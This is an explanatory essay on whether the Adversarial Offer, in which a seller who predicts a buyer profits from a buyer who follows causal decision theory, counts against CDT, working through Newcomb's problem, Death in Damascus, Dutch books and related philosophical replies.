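# Does a seller's accurate prediction of the buyer give a reason to reject causal decision theory?

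## What do Newcomb's problem and causal decision theory say?

According to causal decision theory (CDT), a rational agent chooses the option with the best expected causal consequences, holding fixed their beliefs about whatever the choice cannot affect. According to its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), a rational agent chooses the option with the highest expected value conditional on choosing it. The two theories pick the same option in most everyday decisions, but they can differ when a choice gives evidence about something it cannot affect. Such cases usually involve a predictor, which is anyone or anything that forecasts an agent's choice and sets the payoffs accordingly before the agent chooses. Philosophers have argued about predictors since the late 1960s. In 2021, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer added the Adversarial Offer, in which a seller who predicts a buyer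 profits, on average, from a buyer who follows CDT.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, asked readers to imagine a predictor that had, so far as they knew, never been wrong about their choices. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). The predictor has already forecast the choice, and it put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this except what the forecast was.

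| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, the rate that MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, use, and equally often about one-boxers and two-boxers. Suppose too that the agent cares only about money and values every dollar the same. Someone who takes one box then has a 99% chance of finding the million, while someone who takes both has a 1% chance of it:

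One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

By this calculation, one-boxing is worth ninety times as much as taking both boxes. But the predictor has already acted, so nothing the agent does now can change whether the million is in the box. If it is there, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both pays $1,000 instead of nothing, so the agent gains $1,000 either way.

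### The two formulas

Both theories score an option by averaging the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. They differ over which probabilities to use. EDT takes the agent's credences (degrees of belief) in the possible states of the world conditional on the act:

V(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ | A) × u(A & Sᵢ)

Here A is the act, and the Sᵢ are the states, exactly one of which obtains. P(Sᵢ | A) is the credence in a state given that the agent does A, and u is the value of doing A in that state. The $990,000 and $11,000 above are values of V. Decision theorists often call V news value because it measures how glad the agent would be to learn that they had done A.

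Causal decision theorists reply that the aim of a decision is to bring about good outcomes, and that evidence of good outcomes is worth nothing in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the gap with a coin of unknown bias: a toss that lands heads is evidence that the next will land heads too, but has no influence on it. To keep evidence of this kind out of the calculation, the philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1981 the formula

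U(A) = Σ P(Kᵢ) × u(A & Kᵢ)

Each Kᵢ is what Lewis called a dependency hypothesis, a full account of whether and how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what the agent does now. The agent cannot affect which hypothesis is true, so CDT weights each one by the agent's unconditional credence in it, and the weights are the same for every option. Other versions of CDT weight outcomes by the probability of conditionals such as "if I took one box, the million would be there", but they lead to the same choice in Newcomb's problem.

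Only two dependency hypotheses matter in Newcomb's problem, one with the million in place and one without it. Let p be the agent's credence that it is there:

U(one box) = p × $1,000,000

U(both boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Under CDT, taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead whatever p is. The predictor's 99% accuracy affects the calculation only through p. An agent who is sure of taking both boxes should set p at 0.01, which gives $10,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. An agent who is sure of taking one should set p at 0.99, which gives $990,000 and $991,000. The gap would still be $1,000 if the predictor were perfect. Under EDT, the recommendation depends on the predictor's accuracy, but with these prizes V favours one-boxing whenever that accuracy is above 50.05%.

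Two-boxing also follows from causal dominance, a simpler principle that needs no probabilities. Under this principle, if one option is better than another in every state the choice cannot affect, one should not choose the worse one. Without the restriction to states the choice cannot affect, the principle would support a student who reasons that he should not study because the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He overlooks that studying changes his chance of passing. In Newcomb's problem, the choice cannot change what is in the opaque box, so the principle applies. A one-boxer cannot avoid it by redrawing the table with the columns "forecast right" and "forecast wrong". Neither option is better in both of those columns, but the choice affects whether the forecast is right, so they are not the kind of states the principle requires.

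Cases with the same structure as Newcomb's problem need not involve a predictor. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026) uses the smoking lesion problem as its running example. In this problem, a genetic lesion makes people more prone to smoke and also raises their risk of cancer, but in the usual version smoking itself does no harm. Someone who enjoys smoking would then gain nothing by abstaining except the good news that they probably don't have the lesion. If EDT recommends abstaining, it seems to give foolish advice in this case. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that EDT does not recommend abstaining, because once an agent has noticed his own craving, the act of smoking adds no evidence about the lesion. He extended the argument to Newcomb's problem, where it implies that EDT recommends two-boxing. Critics reply that real agents may not know their own beliefs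 and desires that well, and most of the later debate assumes that EDT recommends one-boxing.

### If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?

The best-known argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer. Suppose 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers face a 99% accurate predictor. Of the one-boxers, 990 leave with $1,000,000 and ten with nothing. Of the two-boxers, 990 leave with $1,000 and ten with $1,001,000. One-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000, as anyone could have foreseen. If CDT is the correct account of rational choice, it seems odd that those who follow it so reliably end up poorer.

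In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis gave what has become the standard reply, that the two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because when they chose, "there were no millions to be had". The predictor had offered them less than the one-boxers. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had already concluded that someone who predicts behaviour well and rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich. James Joyce, a later defender of CDT, answers the argument in the same way. On this view, a fair comparison is between people who faced the same boxes. In the example, the two-boxers got $1,000 more than the one-boxers, both among the 1,000 people who found the opaque box full and among the 1,000 who found it empty.

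So the same 2,000 results support either side, depending on whether one sorts people by what they chose or by what the predictor had left them. The two sides disagree about which sorting is relevant to rational choice.

A causal decision theorist can also concede that a person who expects to meet the predictor, and can still influence the prediction, has a good causal reason to become someone who takes one box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a position on which it is rational to cultivate that disposition, even though one-boxing is irrational when the time comes. On this view, two-boxers end up poorer because they failed to prepare. This is unlikely to persuade a one-boxer, who will ask why a rational person should need to prepare by becoming irrational.

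Lewis did not think his reply should convince one-boxers, and he argued that it could not. If a predictor could enrich the irrational on any account of irrationality, there would be a mirror image of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor announces that he will leave the million for whoever makes the choice that EDT counts as irrational. This mirror image is impossible. If the irrational choice is one-boxing, then taking one box makes the million nearly certain, so EDT favours one-boxing after all. The same reasoning applies if the irrational choice is two-boxing. If EDT ranks the options equal, neither is irrational and the predictor never leaves the million, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more and the options are not equal. An evidential decision theorist who knows the predictor's policy can never expect the irrational choice to bring the riches, because on EDT the expectation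 of riches is what makes a choice rational. One-boxers can therefore keep treating their millions as a sign that they chose well, and two-boxers can keep denying it, without either side contradicting itself, a situation Lewis called a standoff.

Forty-five years later it still is one. Sjölander partly blames writers who claim that one theory outperforms another without defining good performance, and cites Joyce's 1999 statement that he was "convinced that causal decision theory has it right here". The complaint is fair, but a definition would not end the dispute, because each side would want the one that supports its choice. Average winnings by choice favour one-boxing, while winnings with the boxes' contents held fixed favour two-boxing.

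Professional opinion is just as divided. For *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, lists no later survey. Its *Survey Results* show that, of the 1,071 who answered the question, 39.03% accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.19% accepted or leaned towards one box, and 30.81% gave some other answer (respondents could endorse more than one). The other 714, an unusually high number for the survey, skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. Decision theorists lean much further towards CDT's answer, with 73% of the 48 who replied choosing two boxes and 21% choosing one.

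### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem a causal decision theorist knows what to do and still thinks it right after deciding. Gibbard and Harper's *Death in Damascus* (1978) was the first well-known case in which choosing either option is evidence that the other is better. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him the next day. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death goes to the city listed in an appointment book, which someone filled in weeks ago using highly reliable predictions, and the man dies only if he is in that city. Score survival as 1 and death as 0, and suppose he begins with a credence of 0.6 that the book lists Aleppo. By CDT's formula staying is worth 0.6 and fleeing 0.4, so he resolves to stay. But that resolution is strong evidence that the book lists Damascus. If the predictions are 99% reliable, his credence in Aleppo should drop to about 0.01,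 and fleeing is now worth 0.99. If he then resolves to flee, that is strong evidence that the book lists Aleppo. Decision theorists call it decision instability when leaning towards an option gives the agent evidence that another is better.

Causal decision theorists disagree about how much this instability matters. Under orthodox CDT, an agent evaluates options using only the credences he holds before choosing, so the man should go wherever he currently thinks Death is less likely to be. Some authors also require ratifiability, meaning that an option should still rank best once the agent believes he will take it, and neither city meets that requirement. In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce (2012) argues that an agent can rationally do what he knows he will regret, provided his credences reflect all the available evidence about what his acts are likely to cause. The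 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats instability as an open problem that calls for extending CDT, not as a refutation of it.

Both cases have the same weakness as objections to CDT, because a defender can attribute the bad result to the predictor, who left the agent nothing better to choose. The two-boxer gets at least $1,000 and has lost nothing they could have had. The man in Damascus will probably die, but he would probably die in Aleppo too, and he has no other options. This defence would be much harder to make if the agent had suffered a voluntary loss, that is, had accepted a loss although an option that loses nothing was available. The next question is therefore whether there is a case in which a causal decision theorist gives away money they could have kept.

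## How does a seller who predicts the buyer profit from a causal decision theorist?

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe such a case, the Adversarial Offer, in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. A seller offers two closed boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each, and the buyer may buy at most one. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do. She put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy, and nothing in a box she predicted he would buy. If she predicted that he would buy neither, both boxes hold $3. The buyer knows these rules, and he and the seller both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

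The buyer is risk-neutral, meaning he values a gamble at its average payout. He also has no coin or other randomising device that the seller cannot predict. If he had one, he could use it to choose a box, and he would make money on average because at least one of the two always holds $3. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) raises the possibility that ruling out such a device also rules out CDT. It argues that, in a related problem, anyone who really reasoned by CDT would end up randomising in his head, but it leaves open whether the same is true of the Adversarial Offer.

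The buyer's gain or loss, after the $1 price, depends on what the seller predicted:

| | Predicted B1 | Predicted B2 | Predicted neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Buy B2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Whichever box he buys, there is a 75% chance that she foresaw it and left that box empty. Otherwise it holds $3, whether she expected him to buy the other box or to walk away. Her average profit on a sale is therefore

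$1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25

Over 100 sales, the seller can expect to sell 75 empty boxes, for a profit of $75, and 25 full ones, for a loss of $50. She keeps the money in the unsold boxes. On average, she gains 25 cents per sale and the buyer loses 25 cents, which he could have avoided by keeping his dollar. His loss is voluntary, but only on average, since one buyer in four gains $2.

### Why the buyer accepts

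Under CDT, the buyer should treat the contents of the boxes as settled, because nothing he does today can change what the seller did yesterday. What matters is how likely he thinks it is that each box holds money, before he takes his own choice into account. Let p₁ be his credence that she predicted B1, p₂ his credence that she predicted B2, and p₀ his credence that she predicted he would buy neither. The three add up to 1, and a box holds money unless she predicted that he would buy it:

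P(money in B1) = p₂ + p₀

P(money in B2) = p₁ + p₀

Together these come to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1. Two numbers that add up to at least 1 cannot both be below 1/2, so the buyer must think at least one of the boxes has an even chance or better of holding $3. By his reckoning, buying that box gains him at least

1/2 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

Declining gains the buyer nothing, so under CDT he should buy. Suppose he puts p₁ at 0.5, p₂ at 0.4 and p₀ at 0.1. He then gives B1 a 0.5 probability of holding money and B2 a 0.6 probability. He expects B1 to be worth 50 cents more than its price and B2 80 cents more, so he buys B2.

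Under EDT, unlike CDT, the buyer should decline, because EDT evaluates each purchase using his credence conditional on making it. If he buys B1, the chance that B1 holds money is 0.25, so the purchase is worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. The same is true of B2. Declining is worth $0, so it is the best option. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that other theories that recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem also recommend against buying.

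The causal decision theorist need not doubt the seller's accuracy to reach his conclusion. Suppose he thinks he is equally likely to buy either box, and that whenever the seller is wrong about him she has mixed up B1 and B2. His credence that B1 holds money is then an average over the two purchases he might make:

0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.5

The 0.75 is the chance that B1 is full if he buys B2. But if he buys B1, he will find money in it only 25% of the time. CDT still includes the 0.75 in the average because buying B1 doesn't cause it to be empty. An evidential decision theorist would say that the buyer is paying for B1 partly because it is likely to be full when he doesn't buy it.

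Once the buyer has paid, he agrees with the seller. He can now treat his purchase as evidence about what is in the box, and he concludes that it is empty with probability 0.75 and worth 75 cents on average. He could have worked this out beforehand, so he knows when he buys that he will regret it. Joyce holds that an agent can rationally do what he knows he will regret, but here a buyer who does so loses an average of 25 cents a box.

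Thinking for longer does not help the buyer settle on an option. If he finds himself leaning towards B2, that is evidence that B2 is empty and B1 full, so B1 now looks worth at least $1.25 more than its price. If he leans towards buying neither, CDT gives him an even stronger reason to buy. He should then be 75% confident that the seller predicted he would buy neither, so his credences that each box contains money add up to 1.75. At least one of them must be 0.875 or more, so at least one box looks worth at least $1.625 more than it costs.

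This is the same decision instability as in Death in Damascus, except that the man in Damascus had no safe third option. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an even more similar case, the Frustrater, which Jack Spencer and Ian Wells published in 2017, but the agent doesn't expect to lose money in either of these older problems.

The argument assumes only that the buyer has some credences about the three possible predictions and chooses the option with the highest expected value by those credences. A defender of CDT might add that the credences should be well informed, or that the buyer should deliberate before settling on them. These extra requirements cannot make declining the best option, because the expected gain of at least 50 cents from buying follows from every possible assignment of credences. They could at most show that no buyer in this situation meets all the requirements at once.

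The argument doesn't depend on causal dominance, since no option in the table above beats another in every column. Unlike a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem, who can appeal to dominance, a buyer here has to justify the purchase by CDT's expected-value formula and the unconditional credences in it. A critic can therefore reject the purchase and still accept the dominance principle.

### How accurate the seller must be

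Nothing depends on the figure of 75%. A buyer who follows CDT always takes one of the two boxes, so a seller who named a box at random would be right half the time. Suppose she does slightly better and is right with probability 1/2 + e, and let X be the prize she puts in a box. Her average profit on a sale is

$1 − (1/2 − e) × X

and this is positive as long as X is below $2/(1 − 2e). The buyer still thinks at least one box has an even chance of holding the prize, so the better box looks worth at least X/2 − $1 to him, which is positive as long as X is above $2. Any prize between $2 and $2/(1 − 2e) will therefore do. The range is empty when e is zero and opens up with the smallest edge over guessing. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that a CDT buyer is safe from the scheme only if he is completely unpredictable.

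Take a seller who is right 55% of the time, so that e is 0.05. The upper limit is $2/0.9, or about $2.22, and she could choose a prize of $2.10. Then:

Seller's average profit: $1 − 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.055

Buyer's estimate for the better box: at least 0.5 × $2.10 − $1 = $0.05

Each of them expects to gain about a nickel from a trade in which one can gain only what the other loses. The same two formulas give the figures for other levels of accuracy:

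| Seller's accuracy | Prizes that work | Example prize | Seller's average profit per sale | Least the better box seems to gain the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | $2.00 to $2.04 | $2.02 | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| 55% | $2.00 to $2.22 | $2.10 | $0.055 | $0.05 |
| 75% | $2.00 to $4.00 | $3.00 | $0.25 | $0.50 |
| 90% | $2.00 to $10.00 | $3.00 | $0.70 | $0.50 |

The original offer's $3 prize is larger than the seller needs. At 75% accuracy, a prize of $2.10 would earn the seller an average of 47.5 cents a sale instead of 25, and the buyer would still buy. But the larger prize helps the argument because it makes the buyer clearly prefer buying to walking away. If the seller predicted perfectly, the buyer would lose his whole dollar every time.

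### A game that repeats and a bet on rock-paper-scissors

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described a game in which, he argued, a causal decision theorist would not learn from losing. In each round the player says "zero" or "one", or leaves. If he leaves, the game ends and he gets nothing more. If he names a number, a perfect or nearly perfect predictor forecasts which one. If the forecast is right, he loses 1 unit of value and the game repeats, and if it is wrong, he wins 3 and the game ends.

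Suppose the player's credence that the forecast is "zero" is q. If q is at least 1/2 he can say "one", and if it is below 1/2 he can say "zero". Either way he gives himself at least an even chance of a mismatch, so the round looks worth at least

0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1

Leaving is worth 0, so he names a number and loses. His q may change in the next round, since he has now seen one forecast, but he will calculate that playing is worth at least 1 whatever q is, even after fifty losses. To judge the round a bad one, he would have to consider that the forecast will match his answer whichever answer he gives. CDT leaves this out of the calculation because his answer does not cause the forecast. This is why Armstrong says that the player can never learn that the predictor is good at predicting him. He can learn that it is good at predicting other people, and after watching them lose he could willingly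 bet on the predictor.

"Never learns" is a little too strong. CDT allows the player to notice that he has lost fifty times and to believe that he is about to lose again, but that belief does not lower the value he assigns to either answer. For the same reason, the "causal delusion" that *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) attributes to a CDT agent in a similar game, against a predictor with access to the agent's source code, need not involve any false belief. Some defenders of CDT reply that a sensible player would conclude from the losing streak that his answers somehow influence the forecasts, and would leave. He would, but his reason for leaving would be a mistaken belief about causation, at least if the predictor works as Armstrong describes.

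A more serious problem with Armstrong's claim that the player goes on losing for ever is that the value of 1 covers only the current round. A player who gave himself an even chance of succeeding now, but expected to lose three more rounds if he failed, would value playing at 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1 − 3) = −0.5, and he would leave. So he plays for ever only if he judges each round by itself or keeps believing that this attempt will be the last. The Adversarial Offer is a cleaner example because it is made only once, so this problem doesn't arise.

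Predictors with uncanny powers can make all this seem remote, but a bet on rock-paper-scissors has the same structure. Someone offers to pay you $6 if you win, and you pay $5 if you lose. The odds are in your favour, but you know from experience that this opponent beats you 40% of the time and that you win only 30%, with the rest drawn. You can play rock, paper or scissors, or refuse the bet. On average, playing gives you

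0.3 × $6 − 0.4 × $5 = −$0.20

Now do the calculation by CDT. Let r, p and s be your credences that the opponent is about to play rock, paper and scissors. Rock beats scissors, paper beats rock and scissors beats paper, so the three moves have these values in dollars:

U(rock) = 6s − 5p

U(paper) = 6r − 5s

U(scissors) = 6p − 5r

The three moves' values add up to 6(r + p + s) − 5(r + p + s), which is $1 because the credences add up to 1. Their average is $1/3, so at least one move must look worth $1/3 or more. The causal decision theorist takes the bet and plays that move, even though he knows that he loses 20 cents a game to this opponent.

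The opponent here needs only a slight ability to guess what you will do, not a brain scanner. Whether the example is as ordinary as it looks depends on where that ability comes from. If you lose because you play rock too often, you can notice the habit and drop it, and the 40% figure no longer applies. The bet is a counterexample to CDT only if the opponent still has an edge after you have done your best to take it into account. The Adversarial Offer explicitly includes this condition, since the buyer believes that the seller is 75% accurate about the choice he is making now.

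### Losing money and missing a million

Newcomb's problem is hard to turn into a way of taking a causal decision theorist's money. A seller could charge admission, but someone who expects to take both boxes and find the opaque one empty will not pay more than the $1,000 he is sure to get.

Lewis's defence of two-boxers, which compares only people who faced the same boxes, does not help the buyer in the Adversarial Offer. Suppose 200 causal decision theorists buy, 100 taking each box, and the seller's only errors are mix-ups between B1 and B2. Among the 100 people for whom she predicted B1, 75 bought B1 and lost $1 each, while 25 bought B2 and gained $2 each, so the group lost $25 overall. The 100 for whom she predicted B2 also lost $25. Anyone who faced the same boxes and declined lost nothing, so people who decline do better on average even when the contents are held fixed. A defender can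 correctly answer that the most successful people in each group were the buyers who picked the full box, and that every buyer picked the box he thought likelier to be full, but three-quarters of the buyers picked an empty box.

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider the practical difference at least as important. Someone can believe that one-boxing is rational and still reasonably use CDT, because the chance of ever meeting Newcomb's predictor is tiny, which makes the expected loss from being wrong about it tiny too. No one has much reason to make such meetings more common, since the predictor gives away up to a million dollars and gets nothing in return.

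These incentives change when someone voluntarily loses money to another person. The seller makes money on average from each sale, so anyone who can predict causal decision theorists well enough has a reason to seek them out and make them the offer. This is true whether she follows CDT or EDT herself, because the sale is profitable for her under both theories. She can also raise the stakes. If each box costs $1,000 and the prize is $3,000, a risk-neutral buyer still buys, and a seller with 75% accuracy makes $250 on average. So one cannot dismiss the situation as too rare to worry about, because how often it arises would depend on whether people had noticed the opportunity.

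This argument is about the money a buyer loses by following CDT, and a causal decision theorist could accept it and still hold that each purchase was rational when he made it. The argument also assumes that predicting the buyer costs less than the seller earns from the sale. At 55% accuracy and a price of $1, the seller can spend at most five and a half cents per sale on prediction without losing money.

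## Why would the buyer pay to avoid being made the offer?

The buyer's 25-cent loss in the Adversarial Offer is only an average, and CDT and EDT disagree about which probabilities to use in calculating it. A certain loss would be harder to explain away. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a seller who is right only 75% of the time can be certain of taking the buyer's money if she gives him another choice before the offer. They call this version the Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out.

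The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday, on the usual terms. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will cancel Tuesday's offer if he pays her $0.20. She does not try to predict whether he will pay. He knows all the rules, and he cannot commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

| What the buyer does | Result |
|---|---|
| Pays on Monday | −$0.20 for certain |
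| Refuses on Monday, buys a box on Tuesday | −$1 or +$2, on average −$0.25 |
| Refuses on Monday, buys nothing on Tuesday | $0 for certain |

A buyer who follows CDT pays because he knows on Monday that he will otherwise buy a box on Tuesday, even though refusing both offers would cost him nothing. He may not know which box he will buy, but he expects to lose an average of 25 cents on it. Losing 20 cents for certain is better, and he would pay any other fee below 25 cents for the same reason.

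On Tuesday the same buyer would value the better box at 50 cents or more above its price. On Monday he expects a net gain of −$0.25 because he is forecasting Tuesday's purchase rather than making it, so he can use all his evidence, including the fact that the box he picks will probably be empty. An outside observer would make the same estimate.

The two offers form a Dutch book, a set of offers that are each acceptable by the agent's own theory but together guarantee a loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer first consider a simpler way to build one. The seller could sell the box and then let the buyer undo the purchase for a small fee. The buyer would pay it, since he regrets buying as soon as he has bought. But a buyer who knew this second offer was coming would foresee undoing the purchase and losing the fee, so he would not buy in the first place. Putting the extra choice before the sale avoids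 this problem.

### Monday's payment and Tuesday's purchase

The scheme works even if the buyer doesn't use CDT on Monday. A buyer who follows EDT on Monday but knows he will follow CDT on Tuesday also expects to lose 25 cents on average if the offer goes ahead, so he pays too. A buyer who follows CDT on Monday but is sure he will follow EDT on Tuesday expects to buy nothing, so he keeps his 20 cents. The seller agrees with the buyer's estimate. If she thinks he will buy a box on Tuesday, she hopes he refuses to pay on Monday, because she expects to make 25 cents from the sale and would get only 20 from the fee. Paying is a sensible precaution for someone who expects to make a bad purchase, and Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that the prospect of this purchase makes the Dutch book possible.

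Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, reaches the same verdict about a case with the same structure, the Frustrater, which he and Ian Wells had published earlier. An agent can take box A, box B, or an envelope containing $40. If the predictor expected her to take A, then B contains $100 and A is empty. If it expected her to take B, then A contains $100 and B is empty. If it expected her to take the envelope, each box contains $50. The boxes always hold $100 between them, so under CDT at least one has an expected value of $50 or more, and she takes a box instead of the envelope. If the predictor is almost perfect, she almost always gets nothing.

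Spencer then gives the agent a choice between a room where she gets $35 and a room where she faces the Frustrater. An agent who knows that she follows CDT picks the first room, although she could enter the second and take $40 from the envelope. This violates Spencer's Guaranteed Principle, that a rational agent always prefers facing a decision where some option is sure to pay a given amount over facing one where every option pays less. He derives the principle from the idea that a rational agent never prefers to have fewer options. People who expect to choose badly are an exception, since they may have good reason to keep temptation out of reach. Spencer thinks the agent is right to protect herself by choosing the first room, and that her mistake is having the disposition that makes her need protection.

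### A seller who knows no more than the buyer

Dutch book arguments usually require that the bookie know nothing the client doesn't. A bookie who has already seen the result of a race can take money from a rational bettor, which shows only that the bettor lacked information. The seller in the Adversarial Offer seems to break this requirement, because she knows what she predicted and therefore which boxes are full.

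Oesterheld and Conitzer remove the objection by adding an outside predictor. The predictor fills the boxes according to the usual rules, closes them and hands them to the seller, who never looks inside and so has the same information about them as the buyer. Both believe that the box he buys will be empty with probability 0.75, which is enough to make the sale profitable for her on average and to make him willing to pay the Monday fee. If he pays it, nobody needs to open the boxes.

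### Changing one's mind over time

A causal decision theorist may reply that choices made at different times need not be consistent. A theory is dynamically inconsistent if an agent who follows it would later reject a plan that it ranked best at the start, although his aims have not changed. CDT is dynamically inconsistent in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor relies on a brain scan, an agent who follows CDT should pay before the scan to commit himself to taking one box, but after the scan he should take both. Most decision theorists don't hold this against CDT, since the agent can no longer influence what is in the opaque box after the scan.

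An evidential decision theorist can't fairly object to such changes of mind, because EDT produces them too. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. Before the agent looks, committing to take one box is evidence that the million is there, so under EDT she should commit. Once she has seen inside the boxes, her choice is no longer evidence about their contents, and she should take both. The problem may be more general. According to *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024), the assumptions behind the charges of inconsistency against CDT and EDT also rule out every other theory that satisfies two attractive postulates.

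Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that some dynamic inconsistency is harmless, but they argue that the buyer's is not. In both versions of Newcomb's problem, an event justifies the change of mind, either the scan or the sight of the boxes. No such event happens between Monday and Tuesday. The seller made her prediction on Sunday, so the buyer can't influence the boxes on either day, and he learns nothing about them overnight. The only difference is that on Tuesday he is choosing whether to buy. They add that defenders of dynamic inconsistency often argue that it doesn't lead to a Dutch book, but here it does.

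*Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective* (Ahmed 2018) also argues that CDT leads to guaranteed losses over a series of choices. Ahmed blames the same error, the idea that an agent has a special perspective on the act he is considering, from which he may ignore evidence that any observer could use. A causal decision theorist could accept most of this description but deny that it describes an error, since the case for two-boxing in Newcomb's problem relies on exactly this perspective.

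One could also deny that Dutch books show anything about rationality. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility are Dutch books, and CDT is a version of expected utility maximisation. They find it odd to accept those arguments but reject Dutch books against CDT. They do urge caution about judging theories by series of choices and call for more research. But a defender of CDT who sets all such series aside still has to explain the original Adversarial Offer, in which the buyer makes only one choice.

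### Following the plan one would have committed to

If the buyer could commit himself on Monday to buying nothing on Tuesday, he would have no reason to pay the fee. Oesterheld and Conitzer think it realistic to assume that he can't, because people can't bind themselves at will. A causal decision theorist could instead change the theory so that on Tuesday the buyer does whatever he would have committed himself to on Monday. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this policy-CDT. The buyer then compares four policies: paying the fee, or refusing to pay it and then buying B1, B2 or nothing. Whatever is in the boxes, buying nothing costs $0 and paying the fee costs 20 cents, so he never pays the fee.

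Policy-CDT therefore avoids the sure loss, but it makes no difference to the original offer, where the buyer has no earlier choice at which to form a plan. He also still loses money on average in the opt-out version. When he compares the four policies on Monday, the prediction has already been made, so by the same calculation as before, at least one box looks worth 50 cents more than it costs. He would therefore commit to refusing the fee and buying that box, which loses him 25 cents on average instead of a certain 20 cents.

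He would do better to compare the policies as they looked before Sunday, while a commitment could still have influenced the prediction. Buying nothing would then come out best. But policy-CDT would need a rule about how far back to look, and Oesterheld and Conitzer show how awkward such a rule can be. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint. On Friday a predictor scans his brain, and on Saturday he faces Newcomb's problem, with the prediction based only on Friday's scan. If policy-CDT means following the plan he would have committed to before his first decision, he should take one box on Saturday, because a commitment made before the peppermint decision would have influenced the scan. Without the peppermint decision, his first decision comes on Saturday, after the scan, so he should take both boxes. Few causal decision theorists would accept that the number of boxes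 he should take depends on whether he earlier had to decide about a peppermint.

In their other example, the buyer's wife decides on Monday whether to pay the 20 cents, and the buyer decides on Tuesday whether to buy a box. They share a bank account, have the same beliefs and follow the same decision theory. If that theory is ordinary CDT, she pays, and the couple loses 20 cents for certain. Oesterheld and Conitzer say it is unclear what policy-CDT should recommend here, because the plan that would save the money covers both days and each spouse makes only one of the choices. If policy-CDT can't help the couple, it is doubtful that it addresses the cause of the buyer's trouble, since the offers and losses are the same whether one person makes both choices or two people make one each.

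### Ahmed's principle for sequences

A different defence treats the buyer as if he were the couple, with one self choosing on Monday and another on Tuesday. Its main target is a principle from Arif Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, traces this principle to the simplest argument for two-boxing, which relies on the rule that you should not choose an act if you know it would leave you worse off than some identifiable alternative. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this rule also supports his principle that you should not make a series of choices if you know in advance that it would leave you worse off than some identifiable alternative series. The buyer who pays on Monday violates Ahmed's principle, because he knows that refusing both offers would leave him 20 cents better off.

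Ahmed's own example is Newcomb Insurance. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if a very reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box. After choosing, but before seeing inside the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

| | Predicted one box | Predicted both boxes |
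|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

When she bets, the agent trusts the predictor and bets "right", as any sensible theory would recommend, so she ends up in the first or third row. But whatever the prediction was, the fourth row pays $50 more than the first, and the second pays $50 more than the third. Ahmed concludes that causal decision theorists can't consistently appeal to the rule for single acts while breaking it for sequences.

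Schwarz answers that the two rules have different foundations. The rule for single acts tells an agent to make the most of her situation, which includes only what she can now control. She can't control her later choices directly, so she should treat them like another person's choices. No one thinks that a group of rational people must always reach the best result for the group. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The existence of a better joint result doesn't show that either person chose badly.

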